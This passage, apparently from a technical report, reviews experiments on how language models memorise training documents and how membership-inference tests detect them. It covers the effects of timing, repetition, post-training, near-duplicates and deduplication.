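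The immediate effect of each exposure was probably not much weaker in the longer training run, because both runs used the same batch size, peak learning rate and shape of learning-rate decay. Dilution therefore has to come mainly from training between and after the exposures, or from the state of the model when they occurred. A model that has already trained on more text may predict a planted passage better before seeing it, which leaves less to learn from it.

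Six further models help isolate the effect of timing. Each has 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, but Wei and colleagues confined all the planted copies to one half or one quarter of the run. Corpus size, number of copies and relative frequency are the same in all six, so none of these can explain a difference between the models.

The timing of the copies had a large effect on memorisation. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorisation of them, even for texts with 256 copies, which it had processed about once every 47 steps. When the copies came only in the last quarter, the final model memorised more, and more of the text was extractable, than when the copies were spread over the whole run. This happened even though each exposure moved the parameters a shorter distance, because the learning rate had by then fallen to about a quarter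 of its peak or less.

Wei and colleagues also tested these models every 2,000 steps on Wikipedia passages and paraphrases with 256 copies. Memorisation rose while the copies were still appearing in training, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. Such tests give only a lower limit on what a model has stored, so a more sensitive test might still find traces of a text that seems forgotten.

Forgetting is thus strong enough to explain much of the dilution. Memorisation of the first-quarter texts faded over the remaining 36,000 steps, and a single copy in the 500-billion-token run was followed by more than three times as many steps on average. But the timing runs don't show that forgetting explains all of it. The model had also had less training when the early copies appeared, and none of the six runs used the larger corpus. A better test would plant the copies at the same spacing, and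 the same distance from the end, in both corpora. If the larger corpus still weakened memorisation, forgetting could not be the whole reason. Banaei and colleagues provide separate evidence on repetition and forgetting from the training of OLMo 2, another open model.

Wei and colleagues advise developers to place sensitive material early in training and to dilute it in a larger corpus. Both measures also make it harder for an outsider to show that a developer used a document. Failure to detect a document is therefore weaker evidence that it wasn't used if it could have come early in a long training run.

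### Limits of the experiment

Hubble barely tests the effect of variety, because its larger corpus contains more pages from the same filtered source and the mix of subjects and styles stays almost constant. This makes it easier to measure the effect of size, but the results do not show what would happen if a developer added court rulings or computer code instead of more web pages.

The two groups of book passages come closest to such a test. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise popular books better, because web pages discuss them more often. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models. However, popularity is a loose measure of how much related text a corpus contains, and the search for matches had already removed pages that quoted the passages at length.

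The main results also concern exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained two additional models with different rewordings of each MMLU question and invented biography in place of the exact copies. These models did no better than chance on the original MMLU questions, but they retained personal details much better. Given all the other details about a person, the 8-billion-parameter model could still pick out the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% after exact copies. Given only the person's name, it did better after rewordings than after exact copies. A model can therefore retain the facts in a document even when a test based on exact wording would not detect them.

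Each of the eight core models comes from a single training run. Thousands of planted texts make the averages within a run precise, but they do not show how much the results would change in another run with a different random order. Hayes and colleagues found that this variation could be considerable for much smaller models. Repeating Hubble would be expensive, as it took about 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

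Current models are trained on far more than the 500 billion tokens in Hubble's larger corpus. Llama 3 used 15 trillion, thirty times as many. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on another open model, describes a corpus of 40.21 billion documents, roughly a hundred times as many as in Hubble's larger corpus. If dilution continues at that scale, a typical single copy would be even harder to detect than in Hubble.

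But Hubble holds the number of copies fixed as the corpus grows. A web corpus five times as large may also contain more copies of a popular poem or a standard contract, so the text's relative frequency may hardly fall. Removing duplicates limits this effect. K2-V2's developers discarded about 17% of their documents as exact duplicates, though a text can still recur inside documents that differ elsewhere. How much dilution protects a text therefore depends on how many copies remain, which researchers can count when a developer publishes the corpus.

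## One real training run repeated with and without chosen documents

The ideal reference for testing a document would be the same model trained on everything except that document. Hubble's clean twins only approximate this, because two models trained separately from the start can differ in ways that hide the effect of a single copy. Banaei and colleagues came closer by repeating only the last stage of training for a released model, OLMo 2 1B, with some of the text replaced. The model comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

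### How they repeated the run

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe how Ai2 trains these models in two stages. The 1B model first processed 4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. In the second stage, called mid-training, it processed another 50 billion from a more selective mix of web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles, question-and-answer posts and mathematics. The learning rate falls linearly to zero during mid-training.

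Ai2 ran the second stage three times, each with a different random seed, which sets the order of the batches. On the model's page, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, Ai2 identifies one run as the released version and calls the other two exploratory. Banaei and colleagues used the released run as their control. The default download did not match the endpoint of any of the three runs, so they took the control's weights from the checkpoints saved during the run.

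They reconstructed the control's data order and trained a second model from the same starting checkpoint on the same sequence, except where they inserted their own documents. The stage has 23,852 updates, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per update. They replaced 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunks, about one in 500. Because each inserted document replaced official text, both runs had the same length and the same learning rate at every step.

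Anyone can then score a document under both models and calculate its gain:

gain(d) = log-probability per token under the new model − log-probability per token under the control

This is also the reference score described earlier, with the control as the reference model. Banaei and colleagues call it the reference ratio.

### Why the documents come in matched pairs

Documents used in neither run still gained 0.0243 nats per token on average, so a positive gain does not show that the model trained on a document. Much of this average gain probably arose because the inserted documents resembled the unused ones. Separating this shift from the effect of membership requires a comparable left-out document for every inserted one.

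Banaei and colleagues collected mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Within each kind they grouped documents by length, sorted them by how difficult the starting checkpoint found them, and paired neighbours. For each of 7,814 pairs, a coin flip decided which document to insert. The effect of training is then

effect = gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)

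If an inserted paper gains 0.065 nats per token and its partner gains 0.042, the effect is 0.023.

Random assignment ensures that the two groups do not differ systematically, even in properties that nobody measured. It also makes a significance test possible. If training had no effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so researchers can flip the signs at random and see how often chance alone gives an average as large as the observed one. Without matching, the averages would still be unbiased, but differences in subject, length and difficulty would add a lot of noise.

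In one group of 278 pairs, the inserted papers came from LaTeX source files and the held-out ones from PDFs, so the two sides were not comparable. The control had trained on neither, yet its scores separated them with an AUC of 0.84. Banaei and colleagues excluded this group from their main results.

They also checked that the supposedly new documents were new by searching 8.3 tebibytes of data from both training stages for shared passages of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidates. The main results concern 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one copy of each inserted document.

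### How well one exposure identifies one document

One exposure to a document raises the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average (0.0221 nats per token). The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. An outsider could achieve that accuracy only by knowing that exactly one of two closely matched documents was in the training data. When documents are judged one at a time, the reference ratio catches only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.1% rate it catches 0.19%, about twice as many as random flagging would.

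A simple average ignores the fact that some documents give more reliable averages than others. Banaei and colleagues therefore tried a standardised ratio:

standardised ratio = mean difference / (standard deviation of the token differences / √T_eff)

The gain is the mean difference, and T_eff is the number of tokens, corrected for similarity between neighbouring differences. If two documents both gain 0.02 nats per token and their token differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, a document with 400 effective tokens scores 2 and one with 10,000 scores 10.

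This raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.778, but it raised the share of members caught to 8.8% at 1% false positives and to 2.9% at 0.1%. The score does not behave like an ordinary test statistic. A cutoff of 2.33 would normally flag 1% of non-members, but here it flagged 48%, because so many documents outside the training data had also gained. The threshold therefore has to come from comparable documents known to be non-members.

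Even with the better score, most flags are wrong when members are rare:

| Members among the candidates | Precision, reference ratio | Precision, standardised ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 17% | 32% |
| 50% | 79% | 90% |

The last column applies the precision formula to the 8.8% detection rate. The first row is close to the share of chunks that the researchers replaced.

Banaei and colleagues also tried to list members while keeping the average share of wrong entries to 5% or less. In pools where half the documents were members, the reference ratio identified none of the 4,832 members. The standardised ratio listed 54 members on average, along with 3 non-members. When members made up 5% of the pool or less, it identified essentially none. The 5% limit is so strict that, in the half-and-half pools, the procedure could list nothing unless at least ten candidates scored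 higher than all 3,865 non-members used for calibration. Separate thresholds for each kind of document improve detection considerably, but they require more knowledge of comparable non-members.

Scoring more of a document improves detection only up to a point. For 1,616 pairs of long arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 on the first 16 tokens and 0.726 on the first 4,096. Scoring the rest of each paper added 0.003. If token-level noise were the only difficulty, 256 times as many tokens would have multiplied the separation by 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the separation rose only from about 0.3 to 0.85 standard deviations. Most of the remaining variation is between whole papers.

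### Attacks without a reference, and with imperfect ones

An outsider would not have the control used here, since it requires a second run that lacks precisely the disputed documents. Banaei and colleagues therefore compared it with references that an outsider might obtain, and with no reference at all:

| Reference model | Score | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
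| None | Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| None | Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| None | Surprise | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Checkpoint from before the second stage | Reference ratio | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Second-stage run with another seed | Reference ratio | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Second-stage run with another seed | Standardised ratio | 0.725 | 8.1% |
| Control with the same seed | Reference ratio | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Control with the same seed | Standardised ratio | 0.778 | 8.8% |

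The surprise score is the average difference between each actual token's log-probability and the expected log-probability at that position under the model's predictions. This partly adjusts for passages where many continuations are plausible. The score does slightly better than Min-K%++, which makes a similar correction but keeps only the worst-predicted tokens. The correction may matter more than the choice of tokens, but the difference between the two scores is too small to tell.

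The reference-free scores are close to those for single copies in Hubble, even though the documents and training differ. The documents leave a trace in both experiments, and in this one a good reference recovers much more of it.

Results can be quite different when researchers assemble members and non-members after training, as in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for OLMo 2 that covers nine types of data from three stages of training. Banaei and colleagues report that its members and non-members match in quality, date and vocabulary but not in difficulty, and that Min-K% reaches an average AUC of 0.66 on them, compared with 0.56 for Min-K%++. On the matched pairs, Min-K%++ scores higher than Min-K%. Differences in difficulty may explain some of the 0.66, but the benchmark also covers other model sizes and stages, so comparing it with the matched pairs does not isolate the cause. *OLMo-Detect*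 leaves out first-stage arXiv papers because its filter for overlapping text removed all the non-members.

The checkpoint from before the second stage never trained on the inserted documents, but it is still a poor reference. After that checkpoint, the target model trained on another 50 billion tokens, which made some texts easier to predict than others for reasons unrelated to membership. Subtracting the checkpoint's score removes none of that variation.

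Ai2's exploratory run used the same recipe and data mix as the control, but with another seed and in a different order. As a reference, it kept 92% of the control's advantage over guessing. Two such runs differed on unseen text by only 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. A good reference therefore does not need the exact data order. It may need the same data mix, but this comparison does not test that because the exploratory run used the same mix. Someone investigating a closed model would have to guess the mix.

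Banaei and colleagues did not run the full LiRA attack, which would have required many more models. With a single reference model, offline LiRA adds nothing to the reference ratio. If it assumes the same spread σ for every text, its score is that ratio divided by σ, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Repeated documents

To measure repetition, Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times:

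| Copies | Average effect, nats per token | Effect in standard deviations | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 2.21 | 79% |

The effect continued to grow in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.328 nats per token at 16 and 0.726 at 32. A fitted power law gave an exponent of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.04. At 32 copies, the model gave each token about twice the probability it would otherwise have had, and the effect showed no clear sign of saturation.

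As the number of copies rises, detection improves more slowly than the average effect because the effect also varies more between papers. From one copy to eight, the average effect grew almost sevenfold, while its spread, calculated by dividing the effect by its size in standard deviations, roughly doubled. The test begins to detect most members somewhere between four and eight copies.

These detection rates are approximate because there were only about 100 pairs at each level from 2 to 16 copies, and 40 pairs at 32. From eight copies upwards, the threshold also depended on a single held-out paper, the one with the highest score. Even at eight copies, precision falls from 81% when one candidate in twenty is a member to 13% when one in five hundred is.

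The spacing between copies had little influence on the average effect. When Banaei and colleagues placed all four copies within 1% of the run, for 60 pairs, the average effect was 0.076 nats per token, compared with 0.080 when they spread four copies across the whole stage. The number of exposures therefore mattered much more than the interval between them, at least with four copies and such a short stage.

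### Why the final model hides forgetting

Documents inserted near the start of the stage had about the same effect on the final model as those inserted near the end. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because two differences between early and late documents could offset each other. The model has less training left in which to forget a late document, but it also learns less from that document because the learning rate is lower.

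Banaei and colleagues separated these influences by scoring the documents at 24 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 updates apart. The effect stayed near zero until a document's own copy appeared, then jumped and decayed:

| When the copy appeared | Effect at its measured peak | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 nats per token in both rows. The two results agree at the end because of how the learning rate fell, so a different schedule could leave early documents with a weaker or stronger effect than late ones.

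Across all insertion times, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These shares are upper limits because the first checkpoint came, on average, about 500 updates after an insertion, when some of the trace had probably already gone.

In a separate experiment, *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained language models to identify the right web page for a search query. The models best retained the queries and pages they trained on late, while the learning rate was still high enough to learn them. The experiment measured forgetting against the sum of the learning rates at all later steps, which is sensible because a step at a tiny learning rate can hardly overwrite anything.

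The same sum is easy to calculate for OLMo's second stage. When the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the share of the total that still lies ahead after a fraction t of the run is

remaining share = (1 − t)²

If a document is inserted 10% of the way through, 81% of the stage's total learning rate is still to come, compared with only 1% for a document inserted at 90%. The earlier document's exposure to overwriting is therefore roughly eighty times greater, although only nine times as many steps follow it.

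### What post-training leaves behind

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it a useful assistant. For OLMo 2, this post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. Banaei and colleagues applied all three steps to both models, with the same data, order and seeds.

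| Stage completed | Average effect, nats per token | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

The average effect fell, then partly recovered, ending at 89% of its original size. AUC kept falling because the effect had also become more variable between documents. The slight rise in the last column is too small to show that post-training makes members easier to detect.

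Post-training also changed which documents stood out. Across pairs, the effects before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32. A document with a clear trace in the base model may have a faint one in the assistant, even though the average effect remains. The reference model in this test had gone through identical post-training, and an investigator would find it harder to obtain a suitable one.

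### Why a recent document can exceed its share of storage

The name OLMo 2 1B understates the model's size. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) gives it 1.48 billion parameters, of which 0.41 billion are embeddings, the tables that link tokens to the numbers inside the network. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the model could store about 5.3 billion bits. It trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,700 for each parameter, which gives

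average budget = 5.3 billion bits / 4.05 trillion tokens ≈ 0.0013 bits per token

The measured effect of one exposure is 0.0221 nats (0.032 bits) per token, about 24 times the average budget. The two numbers are not perfectly comparable, because the first measures improvement in prediction and the second measures stored information, but the gap is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

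The model's capacity limits the average trace per token over the entire corpus, but the inserted documents came from the last 1.2% of training. If every token in the second stage left a trace of 0.032 bits, the traces would take up 1.6 billion bits, less than a third of the model's capacity. If all 4.05 trillion tokens did, the traces would need 129 billion bits. The typical first-stage document must therefore have a much fainter trace, and later training gives the model a way to reuse the space.

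The ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether a document can be detected. Even at 2,700 tokens per parameter, a close reference model helped to identify recent documents far better than guessing.

### How far the results apply to ordinary training documents

Banaei and colleagues started every inserted copy at the beginning of a 4,096-token window and scored it from the same position. This match between training and testing probably makes detection easier. Ordinary documents often lack it because training programs usually pack documents end to end, so a document may start in the middle of a window, after unrelated text.

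Inserting thousands of documents at once may have made detection harder. The gains of the held-out documents had a standard deviation of 0.0286 nats per token, nearly four times the variation between seeds. A control that lacked only one document would not have produced this uneven shift. Some of the shift may also come from differences in hardware and software, since Ai2 ran the control on 256 processors and the repeat ran on 16. But any reference an outsider could build would differ from the target in many documents, so some variation of this kind is realistic.

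Banaei and colleagues chose the reference ratio before they began, but added the standardised ratio and the studies of forgetting and post-training later. Those later results are exploratory, and the 8.8% detection rate in particular needs a test on new documents. The team tested only scores based on token probabilities, and an attack that used gradients or the model's internal activations might detect more.

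The largest uncertainty concerns the first stage, which supplied almost 99% of the training tokens. Walsh and colleagues report that its learning rate peaked at 0.0004, more than five times the rate at which the second stage began. Each exposure to a document may therefore have had a larger immediate effect, but up to 4 trillion tokens of further training could overwrite that effect. Some web pages, papers and encyclopedia articles appear in both stages, so a real document from the second stage may also have appeared in the first. Researchers would have to repeat a run 80 times as long as the second stage to measure how much of a first-stage trace survives, even for a model with only 1.48 billion parameters.

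## Experiments on variety, overlap and near-duplicates

To separate the effect of variety from that of size, researchers have to compare corpora of equal length. If a developer replaces half of a collection of physics papers with recipes of the same total length, each remaining paper has half as many related documents in the corpus. For any one document, a change in variety is therefore largely a change in the related documents that appear alongside it. These may be copies with a few words altered or different documents on the same subject.

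Hubble kept the mix of subjects almost constant, and the OLMo 2 experiment inserted one fixed set of documents, so neither varied diversity directly. But the OLMo 2 results show what happens to a document when a model trains on others of the same kind.

### How inserted papers affected papers left out

Banaei and colleagues took 60.8 million of their 67.3 million inserted tokens from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. The arXiv papers they held out still gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, and a separate pool of unused arXiv papers gained 0.0440. Unused Wikipedia pages gained only 0.0107, and unused Stack Exchange posts 0.0066.

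This is domain shift, a change in how well a model predicts all texts of one kind, caused by training on other texts of that kind. For arXiv it was larger than the effect of membership, since an inserted paper gained only 0.0232 more than its held-out partner. Nearly two-thirds of an inserted paper's total gain would therefore have occurred even if that paper had been left out. Random differences between seeds are far too small to explain the shift. Its size did not depend only on the number of inserted tokens, because more tokens were inserted from edited Wikipedia pages than from new ones, yet unused edited pages gained less than unused new ones.

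Because of domain shift, ranking different kinds of documents by gain can place unused documents above inserted ones. The average effect of membership was between 0.0178 and 0.0264 in every group of real documents inserted once. The average inserted Stack Exchange post therefore gained roughly 0.024 to 0.033 in total, less than the average arXiv paper that the model had never trained on.

The shift doesn't hide a paper from an investigator who has comparable non-members, because it raises the scores of members and non-members alike. Related texts could also hide a paper by teaching the model most of what the paper contains, leaving less for it to add. There was no sign of this in the experiment. Membership had about as large an effect for arXiv papers as for the other groups, although the arXiv group received 90% of the inserted text. But the official training mix already contained many academic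 papers, so the experiment doesn't show how detectable a paper would be if the training data contained no related texts.

### Similar effects with very different detection rates

The reference ratio separated inserted from held-out documents with an AUC of 0.962 for Stack Exchange posts and 0.718 for arXiv papers. The average effects were similar, so the difference comes from the spread of the scores. If inserted and held-out scores within each source are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, these AUCs correspond to separations of 2.5 standard deviations for the posts and 0.8 for the papers. The standard deviation would then be 0.007 to 0.011 nats per token for the posts and about 0.028 for the papers.

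Token noise averages out in longer documents, but Banaei and colleagues estimate that it accounts for only 9% of the variance between pairs of arXiv papers, compared with 45% for short documents. Domain shift probably contributes to the rest. A paper should gain more if many of the inserted papers cover its subject than if its subject is far from theirs, whether or not the model trained on that paper.

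This makes it unclear whether papers are inherently harder to detect than forum posts. Since arXiv received most of the inserted tokens, it probably received most of the uneven shift too, and Banaei and colleagues could not separate this from natural differences between papers. An experiment that inserted papers and posts in equal amounts might find a smaller gap. In this experiment, post-training nearly removed the gap, as the AUC fell to 0.745 for posts and rose slightly to 0.737 for papers.

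The high scores of unused papers also raised the common threshold, which made other documents harder to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, still at a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 52.0% of Stack Exchange posts, 12.7% and 8.5% of two groups of Wikipedia pages, and 5.5% of full arXiv papers. An investigator can therefore do much better with short, formulaic posts if they have a close reference model and other posts known to be non-members.

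These results support one version of the claim that a corpus can hide a document, in which similar documents hide it rather than the variety of the corpus. Tests on papers became noisier because the model had trained on many other papers.

### False accusations from near-duplicates

Dozens of newspaper sites may carry the same news agency report, each with its own headline or a trimmed last paragraph. If a developer trained on one version but not another, the correct answer for the untrained version in the membership game is "non-member". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested whether attacks classify such versions correctly. They fine-tuned models on the exact text, its near-duplicates, both or neither.

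Liu and colleagues' main experiment used 200 families of syndicated articles from CC-News, a collection of online news, and 100 articles with no near-duplicates. Articles in the same family were not identical but had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5. This is the number of distinct five-token sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with thresholds that flagged 1% of non-members when the training data contained no near-duplicates. When the training data did contain near-duplicates, LiRA flagged 99.7% of non-members.

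A flag multiplied the odds of membership by about 62 when there were no near-duplicates, but by only about 1 when there were, so it then gave essentially no evidence that the exact text was in the training data. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of non-members, two simpler attacks, Min-K% and the EZ score, flagged 97% and 63% of the non-members that had near-duplicates in the training data.

The damage to a wider search depends on how many candidates have such relatives. If q is the share of non-members with a near-duplicate in the training data, then

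overall false-positive rate = (1 − q) × rate without near-duplicates + q × rate with near-duplicates

If q is 10%, a test designed to flag 1% of non-members would instead flag about 10.9% of them (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%).

The exact text still left a trace of its own. Liu and colleagues compared the scores in pairs of situations:

| What the comparison tries to detect | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exact text, with no near-duplicates in the training data | 0.87 |
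| Near-duplicates, without the exact text | 0.98 |
| Exact text, with near-duplicates also present | 0.75 |

Near-duplicates made the exact text harder to detect but not undetectable, though they came much closer to hiding it in classifiers. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label news items by topic. When the training data also contained paraphrases of an item, the AUC for detecting the exact item was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 1.00 when they trained the same architecture to predict the text of the items instead. A classifier that already labels an item correctly has little more to learn from it, whereas a language model can keep improving its predictions of the exact wording.

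An investigator who knew about the near-duplicates could correct for them by including them in the reference models' training data, but only if she found enough of them. For families of eight, including one near-duplicate left the false-positive rate at 70%, two left it at 19%, and four brought it down to 6%, close to the intended 5%. The alternative is to raise the threshold, but when Liu and colleagues raised it enough to reduce the false-positive rate among texts with near-duplicates from 88% to 5%, the test detected none of the members without near-duplicates, compared with 34% before.

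The 99.7% figure probably does not carry over to pretraining, which leaves much weaker traces than fine-tuning. But the exact text also leaves a weaker trace in pretraining, so a near-duplicate may still be easy to mistake for it.

### How much an altered copy counts

Near-duplicates of a passage make it easier to detect, especially when their wording is close to the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured this in *Mosaic Memory* with artificial passages of 100 tokens. They put ten versions of each passage, including the original, in a book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 such books. They then tested whether they could detect the original. Ten identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90. When the other nine versions each had four tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.87, and with 32 replaced it was 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59.

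In a later version, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye expressed such results as the number of exact copies equivalent to one altered copy. They trained models on different numbers of exact copies, recorded the AUC for each, and found which number gave the same AUC as the altered copies.

| Alteration to a 100-token passage | Worth, in exact copies |
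|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Blocks shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover four models from different developers, and the ranges for paraphrases cover three models that wrote the paraphrases. Three copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced have nearly the same effect as two exact copies.

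Meaning mattered much less than wording. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones was still worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements badly distort the meaning. Paraphrases that kept more of the original word sequences were worth more. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. When they replaced the natural news families with paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the article, false accusations fell to 10%, still above the intended 5%.

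Even a change of file format can weaken the measured effect. For the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted as LaTeX text, the effect was 35% as large when they scored the PDF text instead (95% interval 10% to 53%). An author who tests a PDF could therefore miss much of the effect if the developer trained on the LaTeX source.

### Defining membership within a tolerance

Since the trace fades gradually as the wording changes, an exact match is a poor boundary for deciding what a model trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, call exact membership brittle and propose to count near-verbatim variants as members. They choose a passage length, a measure d of how far two passages differ, and a tolerance ε. A passage s is then a member if

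the training data contain some passage y of the same length with d(y, s) ≤ ε

With ε = 0, this is the ordinary definition of membership. If d counts replaced tokens and ε = 10, a 100-token passage is a member whenever the corpus contains a version of it with at most ten tokens replaced.

The change also makes non-membership stricter. To calibrate a test, a researcher needs passages with no close variant in the training data, and holding a passage out of training does not guarantee this. Under this definition, some of the false accusations in Liu and colleagues' experiment would be correct, because the developer did train on nearly the same words. Others might still be false, because articles in the same family could share as few as half of their five-token sequences, and a narrow tolerance might not count such articles as close variants.

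No value of ε fully removes the problem, because a passage just outside the tolerance leaves almost the same trace as one just inside it, and the test will still confuse them. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* argues that the definition should match the consequences people care about, and notes how much existing definitions differ. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters, while for Llama 3, Meta looked for shared sequences of eight tokens.

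If a novelist wants to know whether a developer used her text, a pirated edition with different punctuation should count as her text. But if two newspapers printed the same agency report and only one had licensed its website to the developer, the dispute is about which copy the developer used. Liu and colleagues recommend that an investigator who cannot rule out near-duplicates report only that the model trained on some version of the text. The investigator would need the developer's records to identify the particular copy.

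### What deduplication leaves behind

Developers could reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates before training. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel proposed this as a privacy measure in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022). A common method from the same period deletes repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. Another method, MinHash, finds similar documents without comparing them word by word. It assigns a random number to every possible five-token sequence and keeps the lowest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with many random numberings gives an estimate of that similarity.

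Both methods miss texts that a reader would consider nearly identical. A passage of 100 tokens contains 96 overlapping sequences of five. If an editor replaces four tokens, well apart from each other, each replacement changes five sequences, leaving 76 in common. The similarity is then

76 / (96 + 96 − 76) ≈ 0.66

A filter that removes documents with a similarity above 0.80 would keep both versions. If the four replacements are evenly spread, the versions also share no string of 50 tokens to delete.

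Liu and colleagues applied a filter with this threshold to their news data and trained again. With cut-offs meant to flag 5% of non-members, the loss score still flagged 92% of the non-members whose remaining near-duplicates had similarities between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8.

The same gap exists in pretraining data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed almost half of the original data as duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further variants within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. Deleting repeated 50-token strings would still leave about 2,500 variants within 20 edits.

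These were among the most repeated passages in the collection, and Shilov and colleagues do not expect a random passage to have many variants. They searched only 5% of the data and scaled up the counts. Even so, a model may get several copies' worth of training on a standard contract or press release that has only one copy left after deduplication. Deduplication can also discard the disputed version of a text and keep a near-duplicate. The disputed version is then strictly a non-member, although the developer collected it and trained the model on most of its words.

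### A document with three sets of neighbours

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose that one exposure to a document raises its log-probability by 0.022 nats per token, and that the scores of documents without neighbours have a standard deviation of 0.010. A neighbour has some fraction of the effect of an exact copy, and the effects add up. Consider the same document in three corpora:

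- **No close neighbours.** Only the document itself affects its score.
- **Two near-duplicates,** each worth 0.65 of a copy. Together they add 2 × 0.65 × 0.022 ≈ 0.029, with or without the document.
- **A hundred documents on the same subject,** each worth 0.02 of a copy. Together they add 0.044 on average, but the amount varies from document to document, which raises the standard deviation to 0.028.

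An investigator who doesn't know about any neighbours would set the threshold at 2.33 × 0.010 ≈ 0.023 to flag 1% of non-members. One who knows about them would set it using non-members that have the same kind of neighbours.

| Neighbours in the corpus | Average score if absent | Average score if present | Non-members flagged by the unaware investigator | Members caught by the informed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
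| None | 0 | 0.022 | 1% | 45% |
| Two near-duplicates | 0.029 | 0.051 | 70% | 45% |
| A hundred related documents | 0.044 | 0.066 | 77% | 6% |

To the unaware investigator, an absent document with two near-duplicates looks more like a member than a member with no near-duplicates does. She would flag only 45% of members with no near-duplicates. The informed investigator avoids this mistake, but only if she knows that there are exactly two near-duplicates. If each document is equally likely to have any number from zero to four, she has to raise the threshold to about 0.074 and catches only 18% of members.

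The hundred related documents do the most to hide the text, although each has very little effect on it. If the developer replaced them with recipes, the corpus would be just as large and more varied, and the informed investigator's detection rate would rise from 6% to 45%. This calculation assumes that the recipes have no effect on the text and that the text's trace stays the same size. Both assumptions could fail in real training, so the size of the change is only illustrative.

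### Experiments in which variety increased copying

Researchers have varied the diversity of diffusion models' training data at a fixed dataset size, with conflicting results. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to generate objects such as chairs and lamps from text descriptions, using equal-sized training sets drawn from the 16, 32, 64 or 100 most common object classes. They measured the distance from each generated shape to the nearest training shape, and did the same for real shapes held out of training. Generated shapes that lie closer to the training set than held-out ones suggest copying. By this measure, memorisation rose moderately as the number of classes grew, while shape quality stayed nearly the same from 32 classes upwards.

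Earlier work on images had found the opposite. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, by Gu and others (2023), used pictures from one, two, five or ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and divided each training set equally among the classes. With more classes, the models copied a smaller share of their training images. Mixing more varied pictures of dogs into a set that contained only dogs also reduced memorisation slightly.

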